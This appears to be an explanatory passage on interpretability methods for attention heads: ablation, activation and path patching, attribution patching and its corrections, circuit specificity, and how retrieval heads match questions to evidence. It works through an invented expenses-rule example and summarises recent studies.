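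Ablation disables a component to see what the model loses. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts. Attention masking is narrower because it sets the scores of chosen tokens to minus infinity, which stops the head from reading only those tokens.

These methods can give quite different results for the same head. The invented head from Ana's question pushes the logit difference by 1.95 towards "No" when the rule says "except", and by 1.00 towards "Yes" when it says "even". Suppose the average for mean ablation comes from equal numbers of "except" and "even" texts:

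| Intervention on the "except" prompt | Head's push towards "No" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | – |
| Mask attention to "except" | 0.44 | −1.51 |
| Mean ablation | 0.475 | −1.475 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.95 |
| Insert the head's output from the "even" prompt | −1.00 | −2.95 |

Masking "except" removes a contribution of 1.77, but the push falls by only 1.51 because the softmax redistributes the freed weight to the remaining tokens. The weight on "20" rises from 0.22 to 0.53.

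Zero ablation also removes the part of a head's output that is the same on every text, which later layers may rely on. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since an output of zero has no special meaning to the model. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that the field has not settled on one method. Some researchers insert zeros, while others add random noise.

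Even a well-chosen ablation cannot show which information the model lost. A head that matters for Ana's question might carry the exception, the fact that the text is in English, or the fact that the question calls for a yes or a no. Disabling the head would harm the answer in each case.

### Swapping one activation between two prompts

Activation patching narrows this down by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the experiment as three forward passes. For the expenses rule, they could go as follows:

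1. Run the model on the clean prompt, which says "except", and save the output of every head. The logit of "No" minus that of "Yes" is +4.0.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, which says "even". The logit difference is −2.0, so the model answers "Yes".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output at the final question mark with the saved output from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual, and the logit difference comes out at +1.0.

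These numbers are invented. In the third run, the head's own push rises by 2.95, and later layers add another 0.05 in response. Researchers usually report the result as the share of the difference between the prompts that the patch recovers:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.0 - (-2.0)}{4.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.5$$

The patched model answers "No" to a prompt containing "even". This is good evidence that the head's output contains information about which of the two words appeared. The test provides no evidence about heads that handle the distances, because the 12 and the 20 are the same in both prompts. To find those heads, a researcher could change Ana's trip to 42 kilometres and leave "except" in place.

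Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other measures because each head adds to the residual stream, so the heads' contributions to the logits roughly add up. Probabilities don't add up this way. They estimate that an increase of 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy can miss an effect entirely. For example, a patch that moved the difference from −2.0 to −0.1 would leave the answer at "Yes".

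But the logit difference can also mislead. If a patch merely damaged the model until it had no preference between "Yes" and "No", the difference would be 0 and the recovered share would be 2/6. The patch would seem to have recovered a third of the effect without passing on anything about the exception. Checking the two logits separately helps, because a patch that carries the exception should raise "No" as well as lower "Yes". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) systematically examines how patching results depend on the choice of measure and corruption.

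Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a head's output or in the residual stream, hoping to isolate a single concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this can create an illusion. The direction may combine a part that differs between the prompts but has no effect on later computation with a part that can affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching the direction then changes the answer by a route the model does not ordinarily use.

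### Why the two directions of patching disagree

The experiment above is denoising, which restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Suppose two heads both bring the exception to the question mark, and either is enough for the answer "No". Restoring either head in the corrupted run brings back the whole effect, but corrupting only one in the clean run does nothing, because the other still supplies the exception.

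Now suppose that one head reports that an exception applies and another that Ana's trip falls under the limit, and the model needs both to answer "No". The corrupted prompt this time says "even" and gives the trip as 42 kilometres. Restoring one head changes nothing because the other is still corrupted, whereas corrupting one head in the clean run is enough to lose the answer. With the same invented endpoints of +4.0 and −2.0, the results are:

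| Arrangement | Denoise one head | Noise one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | −2.0 → +4.0 | stays at +4.0 |
| The answer needs both | stays at −2.0 | +4.0 → −2.0 |

A researcher who used only noising would wrongly conclude in the first case that neither head mattered, and one who used only denoising would make the same mistake in the second. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes running both and combining the results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also recommends testing in both directions, and adds that a successful patch does not show that the patched component is the only mechanism, because another route through the model might work as well.

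Backup in real models is usually partial. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later components restored about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. A head that normally adds 2 logits would then seem to add only 0.6. This effect is still visible, but it could rank the head below one that adds 1 logit and has no backup. Some heads push against the correct answer, so removing them improves performance. An experiment that keeps half of the helpful heads and none of the opposing ones can appear to have explained the whole behaviour.

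### Following one connection

When a researcher patches a head, the change reaches every later layer, whereas path patching lets it reach only one chosen component. Suppose an early head moves information about the exception to the comma after "kilometres", and a late head attends from the question mark to that comma. To test whether the two are connected, the researcher passes the early head's clean output to the late head alone, records the late head's resulting output, and inserts that into an otherwise corrupted run. If the answer moves towards "No", the early head influences the answer partly through the late one. Ordinary patching could not separate this route from a direct effect on the answer.

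A head's effect may also depend on what other heads are doing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching heads one at a time generally cannot detect this. They propose changing an early head, a late head, both or neither, and setting the late head's output by hand in all four runs. In an invented example, changing the late head might lower the logit difference from 4.0 to 2.5 when the early head is unchanged, and from 1.0 to −0.6 when the early head is changed. The effects are −1.5 and −1.6, so the late head's effect is almost the same in both cases.

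They ran this test on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. This one completes sentences that mention Mary and John and then end with "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and the task is called indirect-object identification. Some heads copy a name to the output, and earlier heads make them less likely to copy the repeated name, John. Changing an early head altered the late head's effect by a median of 2.6% of its typical size, though the largest change in a typical run was 17%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes, but it was unclear whether they were larger than those for unrelated heads. Because the researchers fixed the late head's output, the test does not show how much the early head changes what the late head reads and writes, which may be the more important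 interaction for retrieval.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Testing each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B takes 1,024 patched runs for one pair of prompts, and testing each head at each token multiplies that by the number of tokens in the prompt. Nanda proposed a fast approximation in *Attribution Patching* (2023).

Let $a$ be a head's output in the corrupted run, $a'$ its output in the clean run, and $\delta = a' - a$ the change that a patch would make. Write $M(a)$ for the logit difference as a function of the head's output, with the rest of the corrupted run given. The true effect of the patch is $M(a + \delta) - M(a)$. If $M$ is close to a straight line over this change, its slope at the starting point is enough to predict the effect:

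$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla M(a)$$

The estimate is the activation difference times the gradient of the metric, summed over the entries of the head's output. Suppose the output has only two entries and changes from (0, 1) to (2, 0), so $\delta = (2, -1)$. If the gradient is (1.2, −0.4), the estimate is 2 × 1.2 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 2.8. The exact patch in Ana's example gave 3.0.

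Attribution patching gets the gradients for all heads from one backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients in training. The only other computation it needs is the two forward passes that record the activations. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL with a text of 100 tokens. Patching each of the model's 1,200 heads separately at each of the 100 positions would take 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs, making it about 30,000 times faster.

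In Nanda's own comparison on GPT-2 small, the estimate was good for head outputs. It was poor for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward layer, where a patch makes a much larger change. Nanda recommends using it to find candidates, which researchers can then patch exactly.

### When the estimate fails

The softmax can make the estimate badly wrong even for one head. For example, a later head might divide its attention between the start marker and the comma that holds the exception. At full weight, the comma would push the logit difference by 3 towards "No". In the corrupted run, the comma's score is 6 below the start marker's, which gives it a weight of 0.002. Patching an earlier head raises the comma's score by 8 and its weight to 0.88, so the true effect is about 2.63 logits. But the softmax curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts an effect of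 only 0.06, which would make the earlier head look irrelevant.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the start and the end. In this example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of four equal steps gives an estimate of 2.67. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) applies this method to the whole model. It moves the input in steps along a straight line from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by each activation difference. A few passes through the model are enough to score every component, or every connection ("edge") between components. But all activations change together along this line, so the average only approximates the effect of patching one head alone.

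Such approximations do not always produce a usable circuit. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets, found that circuits from edge attribution patching explained the models' behaviour poorly, and went back to exact patching.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \delta \cdot \nabla M + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

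Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The matrix is far too large to compute in full, but the formula uses only the product $H\delta$, which one additional backward pass gives. For large changes, the researchers split the patch into several steps and correct each one. In the softmax example, a single corrected step raises the estimate only from 0.06 to 0.29, while five steps give 2.76, close to the true value of 2.63.

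They compared the estimates with exact patching on the five components that mattered most in each task. The errors below are percentages of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
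| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works very well on some tasks but hardly helps on factual recall in the two largest models, where the errors were largest. In Pythia, the patch was so large that one corrected step overshot and doubled the error.

Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the patch. The patched component's own curvature hardly predicted the error (correlation 0.04), which explains why earlier fixes based on that curvature fell short. Zhang and Wang also divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate to get a warning score. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its warning score was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. In Pythia, that threshold caught 89% of the seriously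 wrong estimates, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were seriously wrong.

Researchers can also correct attribution patching's estimates by measuring a few effects exactly and learning from the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the method tends to err in the same direction for a given head across prompts. In two Qwen models, corrections learned from a few exactly measured prompts cut the error in heads' average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79%. This helps on the kind of task where the second-order term did little, but it corrects only a head's average effect, not its effect on a particular prompt.

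### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Even if these methods find a set of heads that Ana's answer depends on, those heads may not have much to do with exceptions. Disabling them might also stop the model from answering how many days staff have to apply, or from adding two numbers.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, indirect objects and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every head and feed-forward block and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of its examples. They checked its consistency by asking how much of each example's own circuit it covered. To check its specificity, they zero-ablated it and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the other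 tasks' circuits. They repeated everything with individual neurons from the feed-forward blocks, and with a second scoring method called relevance patching:

| Units | Scoring method | Share of an example's circuit covered (median) | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
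| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. Ablating another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but they varied so much between examples that the circuit for the whole task covered only a small part of the circuit for any single example.

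The result is weaker evidence about attention heads than it may seem, because feed-forward blocks made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models, and disabling whole blocks would probably harm almost any task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, only three of which were heads. One was an attention sink, and the other two attended to relevant tokens regardless of the task. These two fit the idea that some retrieval heads serve many kinds of question, but they are too few to prove it.

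The scoring method also mattered a great deal. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching produced for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Rankings often differ between methods in this field. The heads that Gema and colleagues select by their contribution to the logits also overlap little with those that patching ranks highest.

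### Can a head's activation carry its computation elsewhere?

If a head signals that an exception applies, its activation should have a similar effect in another text. For example, moving it into a question about library rules that say "even for dictionaries" should make the model treat dictionaries as an exception. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran this kind of test on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

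The clearest case is adding and subtracting times in Qwen2.5 7B. Setting the outputs of five selected heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 for other kinds of questions. A simple classifier could extract task information from the heads' outputs. Restoring the most important head's original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this head has a role in time arithmetic.

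Quirke then took the head's activation from an addition prompt and inserted it into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. But a control patch from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised the same log-probability by 1.34. The head had evidently carried over something about the surrounding prompt, which would have looked like a transfer of addition without the control.

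None of the heads tested transferred a computation cleanly, but the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it may have missed computations that were there. To check the test's sensitivity, Quirke added a vector already known to represent a task. Adding it raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The failed transfers all had to override an explicit request, so they are weak evidence that the heads carry no reusable computation. They are better evidence that ablation, decoding and repair together do not show that a head carries one.

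### What each method can establish

| Method | What a clear effect establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Where a head reads | Whether the answer depends on it |
| Ablation | The model relies on the head | What the head carries; backups can hide its importance |
| Denoising | The activation is enough to restore the answer | Whether the model needs it |
| Noising | The model needs the activation | Whether it is enough alone |
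| Path patching | Influence travels through a particular connection | What information travels, and whether other heads alter the effect |
| Attribution patching, EAP-IG | Which heads are worth testing | The true effect, until someone patches exactly |
| Ablating other tasks' circuits | Whether a circuit is specific to its task | What the circuit computes |
| Transfer to another prompt | The activation carries a reusable computation, if it outperforms the controls | Whether a failure means the computation is absent |

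## How does a head recognise the relevant tokens?

A head attends to the evidence when its query matches the key there much better than the keys elsewhere. Because of the causal mask, the keys in a text don't depend on the question that follows it, so everything specific to the question must come from the query.

### Matching the question's words

*HeadMem*, a method for storing long documents compactly, separates the document from the question even further. The model reads the document in chunks of 4,096 tokens before any question arrives, and the method stores only the keys of a few heads. The model later reads the question without the document, and the method compares the resulting queries with the stored keys. It leaves out the adjustment for word order that models normally make to queries and keys, so any match must come from content.

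To choose the heads, the researchers used 80 questions about texts of 16,000 tokens. The five types of question were two kinds of needle test, a puzzle about chains of variables, and reading questions from two standard datasets. A head's detection score resembles the one for QRHeads, except that it counts only attention to the answer itself and the model reads the question before the text. The researchers averaged this score within each type and then across the five types, so that each type counted equally.

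The 16 highest-scoring heads in Llama 3.1 8B lie between layers 2 and 27, counting from 0. A selection of 2,048 tokens from texts of 128,000, based on these heads' summed attention, contained the answer for 80.9% of 80 development questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard keyword search. On 400 test questions the gap was smaller, at 82.7% to 75.2%. Without the softmax, using raw query–key products from the same heads, the development figure fell to 31.3%, probably because the softmax puts all heads on one scale and gives more weight to scores that stand far above the rest.

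The model also depends on these heads when it reads normally. Masking them lowered its score on texts of 32,000 tokens from 82.5 to 54.4, while masking 23 random sets of heads from the same layers gave a median score of 79.3.

These heads seem to work mostly by matching tokens. The researchers gave the model the same 200 random tokens twice in a row and measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy. The 16 heads averaged 0.195 and the rest averaged 0.023. Across all 1,024 heads, the rank correlation between induction score and detection score was 0.70. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.45.

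The same pattern appeared with real questions. When a question word also occurred in the text, the 16 Llama heads gave 8.99% of that word's attention to the tokens just after its occurrences, compared with 0.38% for other heads and 0.05% by chance. The heads chosen in Qwen2.5 7B attended to the matching word itself instead (7.01% against 0.31%). These shares are far above chance, but most of the attention remains unexplained.

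The two best Llama heads are both in layer 2, where the model has done very little processing, but enough for an induction match. In this match, the query represents the current token and the key at each earlier position represents the token just before that position. The researchers split these heads' scores using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. In the top head, the strongest pair of features usually combined one for the current question word with one typical of positions that follow that word. But the five strongest pairs made up only about 9% of the positive contributions, so even this simple match is spread over many features.

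Ana's question shares only two exact words with the expenses rule, "claim" and "for". An induction head at "claim" would attend to "travel", the word after "may claim", and so find the permission. The exception contains "trips" and "kilometres", where the question has "trip" and "kilometre". A head that matches only exact words could find the exception only through "for", which appears many times in most documents.

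### When question and evidence share no words

The HeadMem paper concludes that its heads miss evidence that shares no token with the question. Yet the NoLiMa benchmark is built to avoid shared words, and HeadMem beat keyword search on it by 24.2 points in texts of 8,000 tokens. NoLiMa links the question to the evidence only by association, as when a question about Paris depends on a sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower.

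The conclusion rests on the variable puzzle, which the two results let us separate from NoLiMa. In the puzzle, one statement might give X1 the value 12345, the next sets X2 equal to X1, and so on, and the question asks for all five variables with that value. Only the first statement contains the number. The heads never selected all five statements, but when the researchers added them to the selection, Llama's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8, so the model could follow the chain once it had the statements. But to find the second statement, a head needs the name "X1", which it can get only from the first. The experiment therefore shows that a single lookup can't follow a chain, but leaves open whether every lookup needs a shared word.

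NoLiMa tests that more directly. The table gives the share of tests in which the 2,048 selected tokens included the needle. The last column is a rough calculation of what random selection would achieve:

| Text length | All 16 heads | Two layer-2 heads | Keyword search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 73.1% | 36.6% | 16.2% | 25% |
| 32,000 | 35.5% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 7.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 2% |

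Keyword search did worse than chance, so outperforming it shows little. But the 16 heads found the needle about three to six times as often as random selection would, so they must respond to something besides shared words. The two layer-2 heads did only slightly better than chance, even though they do nearly as well as all 16 on the ordinary tests. This suggests that the deeper heads can match related meanings after earlier layers have added associations to the vectors. However, the two sets of heads also differ in size, so depth may not fully explain the gap. The matching by meaning is also weak, since the heads missed the needle in almost two thirds of tests at 32,000 tokens.

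### Assembling the request before fetching

Matching the words in a question is not always enough to find the answer. If someone asks how long staff have to claim expenses, the model has to infer that the answer is a number of days before a head can find "30". In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) found evidence that middle layers first build a representation of the request at the last token position, and later layers then retrieve whatever in the text fits it.

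ORION is a collection of 15 retrieval tasks, including questions about stories, translation and computer code. Each prompt has a context, which works like a small table of facts, and a request for one entry. Within a task, any request can be combined with any context. Researchers can therefore copy the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into the same layer of another, and see which prompt's request and which prompt's context produce the answer.

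Take two invented prompts. Prompt A gives another firm's rule, with a limit of 50 kilometres and a deadline of 14 days, and asks for the deadline. Prompt B gives Ana's rule, with 20 kilometres and 30 days, and asks for the distance limit. Patching from A into B can have three results:

| Where the patch happens | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 20 | The request has not reached the last position, so later layers still collect it from B |
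| Middle layer | 30 | The patch carries A's request, and later layers apply it to B's text |
| Late layer | 14 | The patch already carries A's answer |

The middle result is the informative one, because "30" answers neither prompt. In Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, patches before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, and patches after layer 27 mostly produced the answer to the first prompt. Patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model give the combined answer as often as it normally answers correctly. Variengien and Winsor call this intervention request patching.

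The tests covered 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, each only on tasks it could already do. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the combined answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. Request patching worked even when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the patched vector must represent the question's meaning and not just its wording or position. The main exception was continuing patterns in random characters, a task that needs little more than induction. Large models did not show the effect on that task.

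The switch in Pythia-2.8b was abrupt, between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor think that the model builds the request gradually at the question's own tokens, and that attention then moves it to the last position. If so, heads could search from either place, which fits a result in *HeadMem*. In Qwen2.5 7B, heads chosen for their attention from the last prompt token found the answer in 60.0% of development questions at 128,000 tokens, compared with 74.3% for heads that used every question token. On the variable puzzle, the last-token heads did better, 62.5% to 32.5%, though this result comes from only 16 questions. An assembled request for variables might match every statement in a chain, including those that share no word with the question.

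Some misleading text also seems to have its effect by altering the request. Variengien and Winsor inserted into stories a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, that named the wrong city. The accuracy of Pythia-12b, a larger relative of the first model, fell to 15.5%. When they patched in the request from a single clean prompt, accuracy rose to 97.5%, so the later layers could still find the right city once they had the right request.

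### Which heads do the fetching

Request patching replaces the whole vector at one position, so it cannot show which heads are involved. In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, Variengien and Winsor looked for these heads in Pythia-2.8b, using questions about a story's city, season and time of day, and its main character's name and job. They used path patching to find the heads and feed-forward layers that directly raised the correct answer's logit, and kept those that accounted for more than 3% of the total effect.

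Two prompts shared only 18% of these components on average. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt gave an overlap of 83%, so measurement noise explains little of the difference. Even among questions about the city, the overlap was only 23%. One head in layer 22 attended to the city and raised its logit only if the city was Cusco, and a head in layer 20 did so only for Valencia. The heads that respond to a request therefore seem to depend on the answer in the prompt, though the request itself may take a similar form across prompts. Such specialised heads could help explain why Lin and colleagues saw the active heads change from one generated token to the next.

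Variengien and Winsor then checked whether request patching makes the heads behave as they would with a real question. They patched requests for the character's name into prompts that asked about the season. Heads that had attended to the season stopped doing so, and others began to attend to the name. The attention of these heads to the name was only 7% weaker than when the prompt itself asked for it. The model gave the name an average probability of 0.69.

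Changing the attention weights alone had a much smaller effect. When the researchers forced every head to attend to the story as it would for the name question, but left the season question in place, the name's probability reached only 0.14. The feed-forward layers contributed less to the answer than in a normal prompt. Variengien and Winsor suspect that these layers lower the name's probability because it doesn't match the season question, but they did not test this.

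### Keeping each fact with the right person

A query can match several places in a text. If an expenses file says that Ana travelled 12 kilometres and Ben 30, a query for a distance matches both numbers. To find Ana's distance, a head needs a key that links "12" to Ana.

A head that matches words may also pick out tokens that are irrelevant to the question. In one of HeadMem's needle tests, each text contained several needles with different labels, and the model had to answer a question about each. The tokens selected for one question always included the answers to the others, presumably because the needles share most of their wording. The method can select 2,048 tokens, which leaves room for all the answers, but a later step has to tell them apart. Selections were much more specific on reading questions from the SQuAD dataset. In contexts of 128,000 tokens, they contained the answer to their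 own question 88% of the time and the answer to another question about the same text 16% of the time.

One proposal is that models generate internal IDs that bind entities to their attributes. Variengien and Winsor report that Feng and Steinhardt argued for this after intervening on the residual stream at particular tokens. In the expenses file, Ana and "12" would then carry one ID, and Ben and "30" another. A query containing Ana's ID would match the key at "12", even though the word "Ana" does not occur there.

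The causal mask makes some bindings harder than others. One ORION task describes a collection in which "10 pencils are red, and 20 pencils are green", and the model must give the number of green pencils. Each number comes before its colour, so the vector at "20" cannot contain "green". The model could move the number forward and read it at "green", or it could use the order of the list and fetch the number that belongs to the last item. Request patching cannot separate these explanations, because it only shows which answer the model fetched. To do so, researchers have to find out which part of the query matched which part of the key.

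### Tracing why a head attended where it did

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with a method they call QK attribution. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of features. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the two sides, so it splits into one term for every pair of features:

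$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_a \sum_b s_a\, t_b\, \left(f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_b\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The $f$ are the directions of the features, and $s_a$ and $t_b$ are their strengths at the two positions. The invented head from the first section had a query–key product of 32 at "except". Suppose 24 of this came from pairing the query feature "asks whether something is allowed" with the key feature "introduces an exception", 4 from other pairs and 4 from the bias. The first pair would then be the main reason for the high score, and features such as "mentions a distance" or "stands after a comma" would have mattered little.

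Kamath and colleagues tested the method on Claude Haiku 3.5 with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The heads that copied the name were responding partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles, although the behaviour looks like plain induction. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

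With "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches contributed independently. One linked "Mary" to the position after the earlier "Mary", and the other linked aunt names to aunt names. A head can therefore combine an exact match with a match by category. The heads in *HeadMem* may also do this. They look like token matchers on random sequences but still find some evidence that shares no words with the question.

In another case, the match itself seems to serve as the comparison. When the model was asked to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit. When the question used "red" instead, a different group attended from "red" to "banana" because the two clashed. The model did not appear to recall the right colour first and then compare. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer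 from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded to whether 18 + 5 = 23 was correct. Heads of this kind might compare Ana's 12 kilometres with the limit of 20, though Kamath and colleagues did not test this kind of comparison.

QK attribution explains the score at one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at every other position, so a feature that raises every score equally does not change where the head attends. In their work on attention-causal communication, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella measure how far the score at the attended position exceeds the average of the other scores. They then find the smallest sets of earlier components and of directions whose contributions account for that difference. They found that earlier components write signals that send a head's attention to a sink. These signals appear at the token that receives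 the attention in GPT-2, and at the token that attends in Gemma 2 2B.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refined the method by working with the softmax itself. They break a head's combined query and key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Whatever an earlier component writes in one of these directions is a candidate signal. They rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight and remove them in turn until the weight falls below a threshold. They then repeat this for the components that wrote the signals, tracing the circuit back through the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the average trace for the Mary-and-John task shrank from 7,086 connections to 215.

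That task gives the clearest evidence here of how a head distinguishes between two people. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is Kelly, and one of GPT-2's heads retrieves it by attending from the final "to" to "Kelly". It does so because the signals at the two tokens match. Four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes the same signal at the final "to". When the correct name comes first in the pair, that signal can't work, but the head that retrieves the answer still finds the name by responding to more general cues about repeated and parallel structures.

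GPT-2 therefore seems to identify people partly by their position in a list. This isn't a general ID, since it depends on the order of the names. Other models may rely on different cues. Circuits in Pythia-160M varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names. The descriptions of the signals are also somewhat uncertain, because one language model wrote them and another judged them. The description was judged to fit the signal's strongest examples better than random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

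## What do these heads pass on to the answer?

Two heads can give the same token the same attention weight and affect the answer quite differently, because their OV circuits write different things. Suppose three heads attend from Ana's final question mark to the comma after "20 kilometres", where earlier layers have collected information about the exception. The numbers are invented:

| Head | Attention weight on the comma | Change in the logit of "No" | Change in the logit of "Yes" | Change in logit difference |
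|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| B | 0.5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −2.0 |

Head A helps the model reach the right answer. Head B makes the model more likely to reply with yes or no but doesn't affect which of the two it chooses, and head C pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

### Scoring a head by what it writes

Gema and colleagues include the OV circuit in their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS). When the model generates a correct answer token $y$, they calculate how much each position $j$ contributes to that token's logit through the head:

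$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value at position $j$, $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer token. The part after $\alpha_j$ is the amount by which the head would raise the answer's logit if it attended only to position $j$. Of the two heads that read "Eiffel Tower", LOCOS prefers the one with the lower attention weight, because its $\phi$ for "Yuki" is 1.3 and the other's is about 0. (The formula leaves out the model's final normalisation step, so $\phi$ only approximates the change in the logit.)

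Some heads raise a token's logit wherever they read, for instance because the token is common. To discount this, LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle occupies the $n$ positions in $E$ and the head can read from $N$ positions in total, the score for one answer token is

$$S = \sum_{j \in E} \phi_j \; - \; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin E} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales the contribution from the rest of the text down to what a passage as long as the needle would contribute on average. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. The fraction reduces 58.3 to 0.23, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5. The head scores well because the average needle token contributes about 20 times as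 much as the average token elsewhere, even though the rest of the text contributes 12 times as much in total.

The final score averages $S$ over all correct answer tokens in the tests that the model passes. If a head wrote equally strongly towards the answer from every token, the score would only compare attention weights. LOCOS uses only the logit of the correct answer, not the logit difference, so it would give heads A and B the same score. In tests where the answer is a person's name, a head that raised the logits of all names when it read the needle could score well without helping the model pick the right person.

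### Literal and non-literal retrieval

In literal retrieval, the model matches words to find the answer, then copies it. Non-literal retrieval requires some understanding of what the evidence means. Gema and colleagues test non-literal retrieval with NoLiMa, the benchmark whose needles *HeadMem*'s heads often missed. For example, a needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask which character has been to Paris. *NoLiMa* (2025) presents the benchmark as a response to long-text tests where the question and the evidence share words, which makes the evidence easier to find.

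NoLiMa remains hard for small open models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B answers 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly in texts of 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3 4B drops from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an ordinary question-answering task, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy falls only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range.

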